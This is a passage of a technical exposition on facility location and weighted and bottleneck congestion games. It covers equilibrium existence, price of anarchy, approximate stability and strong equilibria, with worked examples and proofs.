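There are $g^2 + 1$ facilities, one at each location in the groups and one at the isolated location. The isolated facility has a load of 1 and, if clients split evenly, cannot gain by moving. At the central location it would get $1/(g+1)$ from each of the $g$ groups, for a total slightly less than 1, and sharing a location in a group would also give it slightly less than 1.

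Clients who minimise their total waiting time respond quite differently to a new facility at the centre. The facilities in the groups have loads of almost 2, and the new one starts out empty. Each client who can reach it sends it weight until her marginal cost there equals her marginal cost in her own group. If she sends $\sigma$, the central load is $g\sigma$, and the condition is

$$g\sigma + \sigma = 2 - \frac{2\sigma}{g}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g\sigma = \frac{2g^2}{g^2+g+2}.$$

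For $g = 10$ the facility raises its load from 1 to about 1.79, and for $g = 100$ to about 1.98. The gain approaches a factor of 2 as $g$ grows but never reaches it.

The failure here comes from the proxy, because the network itself has an exact equilibrium for $g = 10$. Once the facility has moved to the centre, no facility can gain by moving under the total objective. The even-split game doesn't lead to this equilibrium because, in that game, a facility at the centre would go back to the isolated location.

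Krogmann and colleagues conjecture that 2-approximately stable placements always exist and that their algorithm finds them. The gains in their family of networks stay just below 2, which is consistent with the conjecture. Proving that the true factor is smaller than 2 would require a different way of choosing placements. The gap between the lower bound, slightly above 1, and the upper bound of 3 appears unchanged as of December 2026. Krogmann's August 2024 overview, *Two-Sided Facility Location Games*, reports no better factor, and *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations* (2025) studies a related model in which sellers and customers choose at the same time.

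### How much demand the facilities reach

A stable placement can still be poor for the clients. Krogmann and colleagues measure welfare by the total weight of the clients who can reach at least one facility, regardless of how long they wait. This total equals the sum of the facilities' loads, since each of these clients places her whole weight on facilities.

To find the price of anarchy, we divide the most weight that any placement could reach by the weight reached in the worst equilibrium, then take the largest such ratio over all networks and numbers of facilities. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. On the path of four vertices under the maximum objective, the two equilibria reach 13 and 10 units, and their ratios are 1 and 1.3.

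The price of anarchy is at most 2. To see why, let $W$ be the weight reached in some equilibrium, and suppose the best placement reaches more than $2W$.

1. The clients whom the best placement reaches and the equilibrium misses would then have a combined weight of more than $W$.
2. The best placement has only $k$ facilities, so at least one of its vertices is within reach of more than $W/k$ of this missed weight.
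3. In the equilibrium, the loads add up to $W$, so some facility has a load of at most $W/k$.
4. If that facility moved to the vertex in step 2, the missed clients there would have no other facility to go to. They would give it all their weight, which is more than $W/k$, so it would gain by moving. This contradicts the equilibrium.

The proof assumes only that clients with a single facility in reach place their whole weight there. It doesn't depend on how other clients divide their weight, so the bound holds for the maximum objective, the total objective, the even split and any other rule. Krogmann and colleagues also derive the bound for the maximum objective from a theorem that Adrian Vetta published in 2002. Vetta's theorem applies when each player earns at least what welfare would lose without her, the players' earnings add up to no more than welfare, and adding a choice to a set raises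 welfare by no more than adding it to a subset of that set.

The bound of 2 is nearly the best possible. Suppose there are two facilities and two useful locations. The first location can serve 201 clients of weight 1, and the second can serve 100 others. If both facilities open at the first location, each gets 100.5. Neither would gain by moving, because it would get only 100 at the second location. Together they reach 201 clients, but with one facility at each location they would reach 301, about 1.5 times as many.

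For $k$ facilities, Krogmann and colleagues use one large location within reach of $kx + 1$ clients and $k - 1$ smaller ones within reach of $x$ clients each. All $k$ facilities crowd into the large location, where each gets $x + 1/k$. The ratio is

$$\frac{(2k-1)x + 1}{kx + 1},$$

which approaches $2 - 1/k$ as $x$ grows. This is the network's only equilibrium, so the best equilibrium is as bad as the worst, and $2 - 1/k$ is a lower bound on the price of stability as well as the price of anarchy. Since the facilities all share one vertex, the clients' objective makes no difference.

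A central planner could avoid the crowding but would also face a hard problem. Krogmann and colleagues prove that finding the placement that reaches the most weight is NP-hard. Their proof encodes a logical formula as a network with one facility per variable and two locations for each variable, one for true and one for false. Each variable also has two clients, which ensure that serving everyone requires a facility at one of its two locations. Each clause has a client that can reach the locations that would make the clause true. The facilities can therefore reach every client exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

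The choice between maximum and total waiting time therefore affects whether an equilibrium must exist, but not the guarantee on how much demand an equilibrium reaches. Krogmann and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that the price of anarchy is defined only where an equilibrium exists, so the guarantee doesn't apply to networks without one.

Approximately stable placements fill part of this gap. If no facility can multiply its load by more than α by moving, the same four steps show that the missed weight is at most $\alpha W$, so the placement reaches at least $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the maximum. For a factor of 3, this guarantees a quarter, but every network has a placement that is 3-approximately stable under the total objective and reaches at least half of the maximum. The equilibria of the even-split game are such placements, because the bound of 2 applies to that game and the weight a placement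 reaches depends only on where the facilities are. With the fast algorithm, the share is at least $1/(2+\varepsilon)$. On the path of four vertices, where no placement is stable, the two even-split equilibria reach 10 and 9 of the 13 units.

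## Clients who cannot divide their demand

Some clients, such as a person who needs a haircut, must put their whole weight on one facility. Such a client ranks her options the same way under both objectives, so if the facilities still can't reach an equilibrium, the choice of objective isn't the cause.

Vos (2023), in *Equilibria in the Two-Stage Facility Location Game With Unsplittable Clients*, showed that this game can lack a subgame perfect equilibrium but always has one if all clients have the same weight. Vos then co-wrote a 2024 paper on the same game with Krogmann and colleagues. Clients in this game minimise their expected waiting time and may randomise, for example by visiting different shops on different days.

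### Randomising is not splitting

Suppose client $i$ has weight $w_i$ and visits facility $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$. On average she adds $\sigma_{ij} = p_{ij} w_i$ to its load, just as if she had sent that part of her demand there. But whenever she does visit, she brings all of $w_i$. If the other clients' expected load is $r_j$, her expected wait at the facility is therefore

$$r_j + w_i .$$

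Her own weight adds the same amount wherever she goes, so she visits only facilities where $r_j$ is lowest.

A client who randomises equalises $r_j = \ell_j - \sigma_{ij}$, where $\ell_j$ is now the expected load. This is the earlier condition on $\ell_j + t\,\sigma_{ij}$ with $t = -1$, whereas the maximum objective has $t = 0$ and the total objective has $t = 1$.

In an example from Krogmann and colleagues, five clients of weight 1 share three facilities. If they divide their demand under the maximum objective, each facility has a load of 5/3. One client puts all her demand at a facility $f$, and a second client puts 2/3 of hers there and the rest elsewhere. If these fractions are instead the probabilities of visiting each facility, the second client expects to wait 1 + 1 = 2 at $f$. At any other facility, the other clients' expected load is at least 5/3 − 1/3 = 4/3, so she would expect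 to wait at least 7/3. She would do better by always visiting $f$, so the even loads are no longer an equilibrium. In one client equilibrium, $f$ has a load of 2 and the other facilities have loads of 1 and 2.

### One placement, several client equilibria

Suppose two clients, with weights 3 and 1, can both reach facilities A and B. If they could divide their demand, each facility would have a load of 2 under either objective. If they can't, Krogmann and colleagues find three client equilibria.

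| Client of weight 3 | Client of weight 1 | Expected load at A | Expected load at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3 | 1 |
| B | A | 1 | 3 |
| A or B, half the time each | A or B, half the time each | 2 | 2 |

The placement of the facilities doesn't determine whether the expected load of a facility at A is 1, 2 or 3. Even a single client can cause this problem. If two facilities share her vertex and no other client can reach them, she waits equally long at either, so any probabilities of choosing between them form an equilibrium.

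The function $\Phi_t$ from the divisible case shows why there can be several equilibria. At $t = -1$ it becomes

$$\frac12 \sum_j \ell_j^2 - \frac12 \sum_i \sum_j \sigma_{ij}^2 .$$

When client $i$ changes her probabilities, this function changes by $w_i$ times the change in her expected wait, so it is still a potential. But because of the minus sign, it is no longer convex. In the example, it equals 0 at the first two equilibria and 1.5 at the third. Neither client gains by moving alone from the third equilibrium, even though it is not a minimum of the potential.

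Clients who cannot divide their demand always have a pure equilibrium, whatever their weights. Fotakis, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2009), in *The structure and complexity of Nash equilibria for a selfish routing game*, prove this for players who can all use every facility. They sort each outcome's waiting times from longest to shortest and show that the outcome with the lexicographically smallest list is an equilibrium. Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour, in *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibrium in Load Balancing*, allow each job to use only certain machines and show that every sequence of improving moves ends. With identical machines open to all $n$ jobs, at most $n$ moves are needed if the heaviest job that can improve by moving always goes first and picks its best machine, but the number of moves can be exponential if the lightest goes first.

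So the clients reach an equilibrium, but there may be several. Whether a placement is stable can now depend on how the clients plan to respond to every placement. Suppose four clients of weight 1 live at $c_1$, $c_2$, $o_1$ and $o_2$. The client at $c_1$ can shop at $c_1$, $c_2$ or $o_1$, and the client at $c_2$ can shop at $c_1$, $c_2$ or $o_2$. The clients at $o_1$ and $o_2$ can shop only at their own vertices. Two facilities open, one at $c_1$ and one at $c_2$, and each serves the client at its own vertex.

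If the facility at $c_1$ moves to $o_1$, it gets the client who lives there. The client at $c_1$ can then choose between $o_1$ and $c_2$, each of which has one other client. The mover's load rises to 2 if she joins it, but stays at 1 if she goes to $c_2$. The original placement is therefore stable if clients who face such a tie avoid the facility that has moved. If clients could divide their demand, the mover would have a load of 1.5 under either objective, and the placement would not be stable.

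The stable placement reaches only two of the four clients, while facilities at $o_1$ and $o_2$ would reach all of them. Krogmann and colleagues extend this example to any number of facilities $k \ge 2$ and conclude that the price of anarchy is exactly 2. For clients who divide their demand, the matching examples only reach $2 - 1/k$.

### Equal weights

If every client has weight 1, some plan and placement always form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Krogmann and colleagues prove this by taking the loads that clients would produce under the maximum objective if they could divide their demand, and rounding those loads to whole numbers.

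To do this, they sort the facilities and clients into classes by repeatedly removing a minimum neighbourhood set, as in the algorithm for divisible clients, but always taking the largest such set. The average load then rises from each class to the next. In one example, the averages are 2.5 and 4, so a rounded outcome gives each facility in the first class 2 or 3 clients and each facility in the second class exactly 4.

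Such a rounding always exists. We can assign a class's clients one at a time, each time adding one client to a facility with the lowest load so far. If no unassigned client can reach that facility, an assigned client who can reach it moves there, another client takes her old place, and so on until an unassigned client fills the last gap. If no such chain existed, some smaller group of facilities would have a lower average than the class, which contradicts how the class was chosen.

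A rounded outcome is also a client equilibrium. Each client is in the lowest class she can reach, and loads within a class differ by at most 1. Moving to a facility with one client fewer would not help her, because her arrival would raise its load to the load she already faces.

The class averages determine how many facilities round up, so every rounded outcome for a placement has the same sorted list of loads. The averages don't determine which facilities get the extra clients, and some choices can keep the facilities moving forever. For example, suppose there are two facilities and three clients who can all reach locations X, Y and Z, so one facility gets 2 clients and the other gets 1. The clients plan to favour Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z.

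When the facilities are at X and Y, the one at X has a load of 1. It moves to Z and gets a load of 2, which leaves the one at Y with 1. The facility at Y then moves to X and gets 2, and the two keep taking turns moving around the circle in this way. The sorted list of loads is always (1, 2), so it can't serve as a potential here.

Clients can fix this by favouring a facility rather than a location. If they always give the extra client to the first facility, wherever it opens, the second always gets 1 and can't gain by moving. Every placement is stable under that plan.

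In general, the algorithm repeats three steps until no facility can gain.

1. A facility makes an improving move under the current plan.
2. The algorithm ranks the facilities by their new loads, highest first.
3. It replaces the plan with one that favours facilities in this order. For every placement, the plan gives the first facility as many clients as any rounding allows, then the second, and so on.

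The new plan leaves the current loads unchanged, since the facilities with the higher loads are already first in the ranking. It only changes how clients would respond to later moves.

With such a plan, every improving move raises the list of loads sorted from smallest to largest. If a move didn't, some facility $d$ must have lost load and finished with a load no higher than the mover's old one. The clients who changed facility form a chain from $d$ to some facility $g$ that gained load. Krogmann and colleagues compare class averages along the chain to show that only the rounding can account for this.

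- If $g$ isn't the mover, the extra client could have gone to either $d$ or $g$ both before and after the move. The plan gave it to $d$ before and to $g$ after, although their ranking didn't change.
- If $g$ is the mover, it had a lower load than $d$ before the move, so it ranks below $d$. But the plan gave it an extra client that $d$ could have had.

Both cases contradict the plan's ranking, so the list keeps rising. Because each placement has only one list, no placement can repeat. There are finitely many placements, so the algorithm must stop.

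This guarantee is weaker than the one for clients who divide their demand under the maximum objective, where the facilities stop moving whichever equilibria the clients choose. Here, the clients' plan has to change along the way. A full plan covers exponentially many placements, so the algorithm computes responses only for the current placement and those one move away, which takes polynomial time per round. Krogmann and colleagues leave open how many rounds the algorithm needs.

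### Unequal weights

When clients have unequal weights, a game with only three clients and two facilities may have no equilibrium. In an instance from Krogmann and colleagues, the clients at vertices $a$, $b$ and $c$ have weights 3, 2 and 1. The client at $a$ can shop at all three vertices, while the other two can shop only at their own. The table gives a facility's load for each vertex it could choose. When both facilities choose the same vertex, the load of each depends on the clients' plan.

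| Other facility at | Load at $a$ | Load at $b$ | Load at $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 to 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $b$ | 3 | 2 to 3 | 4 |
| $c$ | 3 | 2 | 1 to 3 |

The client of weight 3 chooses the facility with the least demand from other clients, so she prefers $a$ to $c$ and $c$ to $b$. If the facilities start at $a$ and $b$, the one at $a$ moves to $c$ and raises its load from 3 to 4. The one at $b$ then moves to $a$, which raises its load from 2 to 3 and draws the large client away from $c$. The facility at $c$ is left with a load of 1, so it moves to $b$, where its load is 2. The facilities are back at $a$ and $b$, but have swapped places.

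The facilities can't settle at the same vertex either, whatever plan the clients adopt. Two facilities at $a$ share 3 units, so one of them has at most 1.5 and could get 2 by moving to $b$. Two at $b$ share 5, so one has at most 2.5 and could get 4 by moving to $c$. Two at $c$ share 4, so one has at most 2 and could get 3 by moving to $a$.

When the facility at $b$ moves to $a$, its load rises by 1 to 3, while the other facility's load falls from 4 to 1. If clients could divide their demand, then under the maximum objective the facility that lost load would still have at least as much as the one that moved. Here the large client must switch all 3 of her units together.

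If these clients could divide their demand, the placement $(b, c)$ would be an equilibrium under both objectives. The loads would be 3 and 3 under the maximum objective and 3.25 and 2.75 under the total objective, and no move would give either facility more than 2.5. By contrast, the path of four vertices with weights 3, 2, 7 and 1 has no equilibrium when clients divide their demand under the total objective. If they can't divide it, $(v_2, v_4)$ is an equilibrium with loads of 5 and 8, provided the clients don't favour a facility that moves from $v_2$ to $v_4$.

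| Network | Divisible, maximum | Divisible, total | Indivisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path with weights 3, 2, 7, 1 | Equilibrium | None | Equilibrium |
| Three clients with weights 3, 2, 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | None |

So the total objective is not the only thing that can destroy an equilibrium. Indivisible demand can do it too, and on networks where the total objective does no harm. (The entries for divisible clients on the second network and indivisible clients on the first are calculations from the rules of the game, not published results.)

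### How unstable it can get

In the three-client instance, some facility can raise its load by a third even in the best placements. Krogmann and colleagues found a worse network, with six clients and two facilities, in which some facility can always multiply its load by almost the golden ratio, $\varphi = (1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$.

The main cycle uses three of the network's vertices. A facility alone in the network would attract a demand of 2 at $v_1$, slightly less than 2 at $v_2$, and $2/\varphi \approx 1.236$ at $v_5$. No two vertices share more than one client, and a shared client goes to the facility that would have less demand without her.

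1. The facilities start at $v_1$ and $v_5$, with loads of 2 and 1.236.
2. The one at $v_5$ moves to $v_2$ and gets almost 2. It takes a large client from $v_1$, where the load drops to 0.764.
3. The one at $v_1$ moves to $v_5$ and gets 1.236. It takes a client from $v_2$, where the load drops to 1.236.
4. The one at $v_2$ moves to $v_1$ and gets 2, and the cycle starts again with the roles reversed.

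The loads 0.764, 1.236 and 2 increase by a factor of $\varphi$ at each step, so every move gains a facility about 62%. Two of the remaining vertices keep the facilities from staying at the same vertex. For example, two facilities at $v_2$ average about 1 unit each, and one could get 1.618 by moving to $v_3$.

No factor below $\varphi$ therefore works for every network, and it is not known whether $\varphi$ itself does. The best general guarantee is still a factor of $k$. For clients who can divide their demand, Krogmann and colleagues proved a factor of 3 with the total objective.

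Deciding whether a network has an $\alpha$-approximately stable placement is NP-complete for any factor $\alpha$ below $\varphi$. A proposed solution is easy to check, because it only has to include the clients' responses to the placement and to each single move away from it. Krogmann and colleagues show that finding one is hard by encoding a logical formula as a network in which each facility may open only at certain vertices.

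One part of the network has a "true" location, a "false" location and one facility for each variable. If some assignment satisfies the formula, these facilities can serve every client there and each get slightly more than 1. Otherwise some client goes unserved, and at least one facility gets no more than 1.

Any of these facilities can get a load of $\alpha$ by moving to a separate vertex. A facility with a load of more than 1 would increase its load by a factor of less than $\alpha$, so it may stay. A facility with a load of 1 or less can increase its load by a factor of at least $\alpha$. If it moves, it takes a client of weight $\alpha$ from a second facility, which can then gain a factor of $\alpha$ by joining a third facility on the six-client network. The second and third facilities can never settle there, so the whole network has an approximately stable placement only if the formula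 can be satisfied.

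## Players who need several resources at once

A client in the facility game can use one shop or several, and she can move demand between them a little at a time. A driver has less freedom because she needs every link of her route. In a general congestion game, each player chooses one set of resources from those available to her, such as the links of a route, and places her whole weight on every resource in the set. The cost of a resource depends on its load and never falls as the load grows.

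With summed costs, a player adds up the costs of all the resources she uses. The total objective also multiplies this sum by her weight, but that doesn't change how she ranks her options. With the worst-cost objective, she cares only about the highest-cost resource in her set, and the game is called a bottleneck congestion game. This objective suits data networks, where the most congested link on a route largely determines how fast a stream of packets gets through.

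Players who need several resources can rank their options differently under the two objectives, unlike clients who put their whole weight on one facility. For example, a route with three links that each have a wait of 10 is worse than a route with one link that has a wait of 20 if the player minimizes total waiting time, but better if the player minimizes the maximum.

### Summed costs and unequal weights

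Under summed costs, Rosenthal's potential guarantees an equilibrium if all players have the same weight, but there may be none if the weights differ. Lavy Libman and Ariel Orda published the first example of a network game without an equilibrium in 2001, and two other groups, led by Dimitris Fotakis and Michel Goemans, published others in 2005. *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games* (Milchtaich 2015) gives a version with two players, with weights 1 and 2. Both travel from O to D through a network with two junctions, U and V. The table gives the cost of each link to anyone who uses it.

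| Link | Cost at load $x$ | Load 1 | Load 2 | Load 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O to U | $\tfrac98 x^2$ | 1.125 | 4.5 | 10.125 |
| O to V | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| U to D | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| V to D | $5x$ | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| U to V | $15x$ | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| O to D | $31x$ | 31 | 62 | 93 |

The four routes are OUD, OVD, OUVD and the direct link OD. Suppose the light player takes OUVD and the heavy player takes OUD. They share the link from O to U, which has a load of 3. The light player's total is 10.125 + 15 + 5 = 30.125, and the heavy player's is 10.125 + 32 = 42.125. From there, the players can keep switching routes forever, with each switch lowering the total of the player who makes it.

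| Light player | Heavy player | Light player's sum | Heavy player's sum | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OUVD | OUD | 30.125 | 42.125 | Heavy player to OVD |
| OUVD | OVD | 31.125 | 42 | Light player to OD |
| OD | OVD | 31 | 37 | Heavy player to OUD |
| OD | OUD | 31 | 36.5 | Light player to OUVD |

No other pair of routes is an equilibrium. The light player's best reply is always OUVD or OD. If the light player takes OUVD, the heavy player's best reply is OVD, but the light player then prefers OD. If the light player takes OD, the heavy player's best reply is OUD, but the light player then prefers OUVD.

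If the same players care only about their worst link, the heavy player always chooses OVD, where its worst link costs 27 whatever the light player does. Every other route has a link that would cost the heavy player at least 30. The light player then chooses OUVD, where its worst link costs 15, compared with at least 27 on any other route. This is the only equilibrium. Under summed costs, the light player left this outcome because the direct link cost 31, slightly less than the total of 31.125 on OUVD. Now it stays, because 31 is more than its worst-link cost of 15.

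The instability under summed costs is slight. In the first row of the cycle, the heavy player can reduce its cost by only 0.3%. Milchtaich notes that reducing the coefficient from 9/8 to 10/9 makes OUD and OVD both cost the heavy player 42, and the first row becomes an equilibrium.

Rosenthal's potential fails here because it adds up the delays players would face if they joined each resource one at a time. The order in which they join doesn't affect this sum when their weights are equal, but it can when their weights differ. On the link from O to U, the sum is 1.125 + 10.125 if the light player joins first and 4.5 + 10.125 if the heavy player does.

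### Which cost functions guarantee an equilibrium

We can sometimes remove the dependence on order by multiplying each player's cost by her weight. Suppose a resource costs $ax + b$ at load $x$, and players of weight $w_1$ and $w_2$ join it in that order. Their weighted costs add up to

$$w_1(aw_1 + b) + w_2\big(a(w_1+w_2) + b\big) = a(w_1^2 + w_1w_2 + w_2^2) + b(w_1+w_2).$$

The right-hand side stays the same if we swap the players, so Rosenthal's argument works for straight-line costs with any weights.

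Exponential costs also work, for a different reason. Suppose resource $r$ costs $a_re^{\phi x} + b_r$, with the same $\phi > 0$ for every resource. When a player of weight $w$ brings the load up to $x$, the quantity $a_re^{\phi x}$ grows by

$$a_re^{\phi x} - a_re^{\phi(x-w)} = (1 - e^{-\phi w})\,a_re^{\phi x}.$$

This is a fixed fraction of the exponential part of her cost there, and the fraction depends on her weight but not on the resource. The potential is the sum of $a_re^{\phi \ell_r}$ over all resources plus, for each player, the same fraction of her constants $b_r$. When a player moves, the potential changes by her fraction of the change in her cost. If $\phi$ differed between resources, so would the fraction, and the argument would fail.

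In *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, Harks and Klimm (2012) proved that these are the only continuous cost functions that guarantee an equilibrium for three or more players. More precisely, for any collection of continuous functions, every weighted congestion game with costs from the collection has a pure equilibrium if and only if the collection meets one of two conditions.

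- All the functions are straight lines.
- All of them have the form $ae^{\phi x} + b$, where $a$ and $b$ may vary but $\phi$ is the same throughout.

Games with only two players have a looser condition. Each cost function must be monotonic, and any two that aren't constant must be related by $c_1(x) = a\,c_2(x) + b$ for some constants $a$ and $b$. Milchtaich's network violates this condition because some of its links have costs proportional to $x$ and one has a cost proportional to $x^2$. If we replace the quadratic cost with $3.375x$, which gives the same 10.125 at load 3, all the costs are straight lines and an equilibrium must exist. That equilibrium is the third row of the cycle, where the heavy player has a cost of 37 and would now have a cost of 6.75 + 32 = 38.75 on OUD.

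These conditions exclude some widely used models. The standard formula for travel times on roads, from the US Bureau of Public Roads, uses the fourth power of traffic. A common formula for delays in data networks is $1/(u - x)$, where $u$ is the link's capacity. Harks and Klimm point out that with either formula, some games with three players and identical resources have no equilibrium.

A game can still have an equilibrium with other cost functions if the players' choices are limited enough. Harks and Klimm credit Heiner Ackermann and colleagues with proving that an equilibrium exists for all nondecreasing costs if the sets of resources each player can choose are the bases of a matroid. This means that, given any two of her sets, a player can replace any resource in the first with some resource from the second and get another of her sets. A player who needs any three out of ten servers can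 do this, but a driver usually can't swap one link of her route for a link of another route. Ackermann and colleagues also proved that any weaker condition on the structure of the players' sets would allow a game without an equilibrium.

Milchtaich studied the shape of the network instead. An equilibrium is guaranteed for all weights and nondecreasing costs if the network consists of parallel links, is one of a few small variants of three parallel links, or is made by joining such networks end to end. On any other network, some game has no equilibrium. Every finite game is equivalent to a weighted network congestion game in which certain links are open only to certain players. This includes the game in which Ann wants to be in the same shop as Bob and he wants to avoid her.

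Approximate equilibria always exist, but the guarantee weakens as costs become steeper. Earlier work had shown that when costs are polynomials of degree $d$ with no negative coefficients, there is an outcome in which no player can reduce her summed cost by more than a factor of $d$. In *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2020) constructed games with such costs in which no factor below roughly $\sqrt d/\ln d$ is enough. For arbitrary nondecreasing costs and $n$ players, they proved that a factor of $n$ always suffices and that a factor of about $n/\ln n$ can be necessary.

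### Why worst costs always allow an equilibrium

With the worst-cost objective, every finite game has a pure equilibrium for any player weights, any sets the players can choose from, and any nondecreasing cost functions. In *The Price of Anarchy in Networks with Bottleneck Objectives*, Banner and Orda (2004) proved this for routes through a network. Harks, Klimm and Möhring proved a more general result in *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property*.

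Suppose a player changes her set of resources and her longest wait falls from $x$ to $y$. Any other player whose longest wait rises as a result will still wait at most $y$.

1. Take a player whose worst cost has risen, and look at the resource that is now her most expensive one. She hasn't changed her set, so she was already using this resource. It used to cost less, since otherwise her worst cost would not have risen.
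2. The resource can only have become more expensive because the mover joined it. The mover therefore uses it now.
3. The mover's worst cost is at least the cost of this resource. The player who was hurt thus pays at most $y$, which is less than $x$.

(The lemma for facilities under the maximum objective is the mirror image of this one, with high loads in place of low costs.)

We can sort the players' costs from highest to lowest and compare the lists before and after the move. Anyone whose cost rises ends up below $x$, so no cost that was $x$ or more can rise, and every cost that was below $x$ stays below $x$. The mover's cost drops from $x$ to $y$. The first entry that changes in the sorted list therefore gets smaller. Since this happens with every improving move, a finite game must have an equilibrium.

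Harks, Klimm and Möhring say a game has the lexicographical improvement property if we can assign a list of numbers to every outcome so that the sorted list gets lexicographically smaller with each improving move. This must hold for moves by groups of players as well as by individuals.

The third step of the proof fails for summed costs. The mover's cost is at least that of the resource she shares with the player she has hurt, but that player may also use other resources with high costs. This happens at the end of the cycle on Milchtaich's network, when the light player moves from OD to OUVD. The heavy player's cost on the link from O to U rises from 4.5 to 10.125, and the link from U to D adds another 32. The heavy player's sum therefore rises from 36.5 to 42.125, while the light player's sum is only 30.125. Over the cycle, the sorted list of sums falls from (42.125, 30.125) to (42, 31.125),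 (37, 31) and (36.5, 31), and then this last move returns it to (42.125, 30.125). If only the worst cost counts, the same move leaves the heavy player's cost at 32.

### Turning the list into a single number

The sorted list can be replaced by an ordinary potential function, the sum of the players' costs raised to a sufficiently high power $M$:

$$P_M = \sum_i (\text{cost of player } i)^M .$$

Suppose two players share a resource with a delay of 1, which would rise to 9 with three users. A third player waits 10 on a resource of her own. If she joins the other two, the sorted list of delays goes from (10, 1, 1) to (9, 9, 9), which counts as an improvement because the first entry falls. However, the sum of the delays rises from 12 to 27, and the sum of their squares rises from 102 to 243. Raising the delays to the eleventh power is enough to make the sum fall, since $10^{11}$ is more than $3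 \times 9^{11}$.

In general, suppose the first entry that changes falls from $u$ to $v$ in a list of $q$ entries. From that entry onwards, no entry in the new list is greater than $v$, so their $M$th powers add up to at most $qv^M$. The sum falls if $u^M > qv^M$, which means

$$M > \frac{\ln q}{\ln(u/v)} .$$

A finite game has finitely many improving moves, so we can choose one $M$ that is high enough for all of them. The potential shows that the players eventually stop, but not that they stop soon. The bound that Harks, Klimm and Möhring derive from it is exponential in $M$.

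### Strong equilibria

A strong equilibrium is an outcome from which no group of players can deviate so that every member gains. Ordinary equilibria rule out only deviations by single players. The proof for worst costs extends to groups almost unchanged. Let $x$ be the highest cost of any group member before the deviation. If an outsider is worse off afterwards, some member has joined her highest-cost resource. Her cost is at most that member's new cost, which is lower than before and therefore below $x$. All the members' costs are also below $x$ after the deviation. The sorted list falls again, so every bottleneck congestion game has a strong equilibrium.

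The proof still holds when the cost of a resource depends on which players use it, as long as that cost doesn't rise when someone leaves. In a wireless network, for example, some pairs of devices may interfere with each other more than others do. The proof also holds when players attach different values to the same worst cost, provided each prefers a lower cost to a higher one.

Under summed costs, a game can lack a strong equilibrium even if all players have the same weight. *Computing pure Nash and strong equilibria in bottleneck congestion games* (Harks, Hoefer and colleagues, 2012) mentions the prisoner's dilemma as a simple game without one. The following congestion game has the same structure. Ann always uses link A and Bob always uses link B. Each also needs a second link, either a private one that costs 3 or the other player's link. Links A and B each cost nothing when one player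 uses them and cost each player 2 when both do.

| | Bob adds his private link | Bob adds link A |
|---|---|---|
| Ann adds her private link | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 5, Bob 2 |
| Ann adds link B | Ann 2, Bob 5 | Ann 4, Bob 4 |

Adding the other player's link cuts Ann's waiting time by 1 whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to add the other's link, and each then waits 4. If they both switched to their private links, each would wait only 3, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

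With the worst-cost objective, Ann and Bob each have a cost of 2 when they use each other's links. If both switched to their private links, each would have a cost of 3. No player can have a cost below 2 in any outcome, so the same choices now form a strong equilibrium. The result differs because the delay that each player causes on the other's own link adds 2 to a sum, but doesn't raise the worst cost of a player who already has a cost of 2 elsewhere.

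### Players who can split their demand over several routes

Suppose players can split their demand over the sets available to them, for example by sending some along each of several routes. A player's worst cost is the highest cost among the resources on which she places any demand at all. This makes the worst cost discontinuous, even if the resources' own costs are continuous.

Harks, Klimm and Möhring give an example with one player who can split one unit of demand between two links. The first link's cost equals its load, and the second always costs 2. If she sends everything over the first link, her worst cost is 1. If she sends even a millionth of her demand over the second, her worst cost is 2. Kakutani's theorem, which proves that equilibria exist for clients with the total objective, doesn't apply directly to costs that jump like this.

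Banner and Orda's 2004 report covers players who can split their demand, but its proof sketch uses a theorem that requires continuous costs. Their 2007 journal article instead uses a theorem that Philip Reny published in 1999 for games with discontinuous payoffs. One of the theorem's conditions is that mixing two divisions of demand never gives a player a higher cost than the worse of the two. This holds for worst costs because the mixture's load on each resource is no more than the larger of the two original loads. Another condition is, roughly, that at any outcome other than an equilibrium, some player can make a change that would still help her if the others altered their choices slightly.

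Harks, Klimm and Möhring instead proved existence directly, by listing the resources' costs rather than the players'. A resource's cost depends only on its load, so it doesn't jump when a player starts to use the resource. Suppose first that costs rise strictly with load. If a player reduces her worst cost from $x$, the cost of every resource that cost her $x$ falls, either because she has stopped using it, which lowers its load, or because she still uses it and it must now cost less than $x$. Any resource whose cost rises is one she now uses, so it costs less than $x$. The sorted list of resource costs therefore falls, just as the sorted list of loads did when clients divided their demand among shops.

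Since there are infinitely many ways to divide demand, the moves might never end even though each one lowers the list. But we can find the division with the lowest list by making the highest cost as low as possible, then the second highest, and so on. A minimum exists at each step because the costs are continuous and the set of possible divisions is closed and bounded. The resulting division is a strong equilibrium, because any improving move by a player or group would produce a lower list, and none exists.

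If a resource's cost can stay flat as its load grows, the list of resource costs can rise even when a player lowers her own cost. Suppose two players with one unit each both use a resource that always costs 10, and another resource, whose cost equals its load, is empty. If one player moves to the empty resource, her cost falls from 10 to 1, but the list rises from (10, 0) to (10, 1). Harks, Klimm and Möhring correct this by using each resource's load to break ties between equal costs. The first resource still costs 10, but its load has fallen from 2 to 1, so the corrected list falls.

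### How costly bottleneck equilibria can be

Every bottleneck game has a strong equilibrium that minimizes the highest cost to any player. It is the outcome with the lexicographically smallest list of players' costs, sorted from highest to lowest. The price of stability is therefore 1 if we measure an outcome by its highest player cost.

Other equilibria can be much worse, because a player has no reason to avoid resources that cost less than her worst one. Suppose one player must use link R and the other must use link S, each with one unit of demand, and each link's cost equals its load. Each player can also take an unnecessary detour over the other's link. Without detours, each player has a cost of 1. If both take the detour, each link has a load of 2 and each player's cost rises to 2. Neither can lower her cost by giving up her detour alone, because the other player's detour still loads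 the link she must use. With $m$ players and $m$ links, everyone's cost could be $m$ instead of 1.

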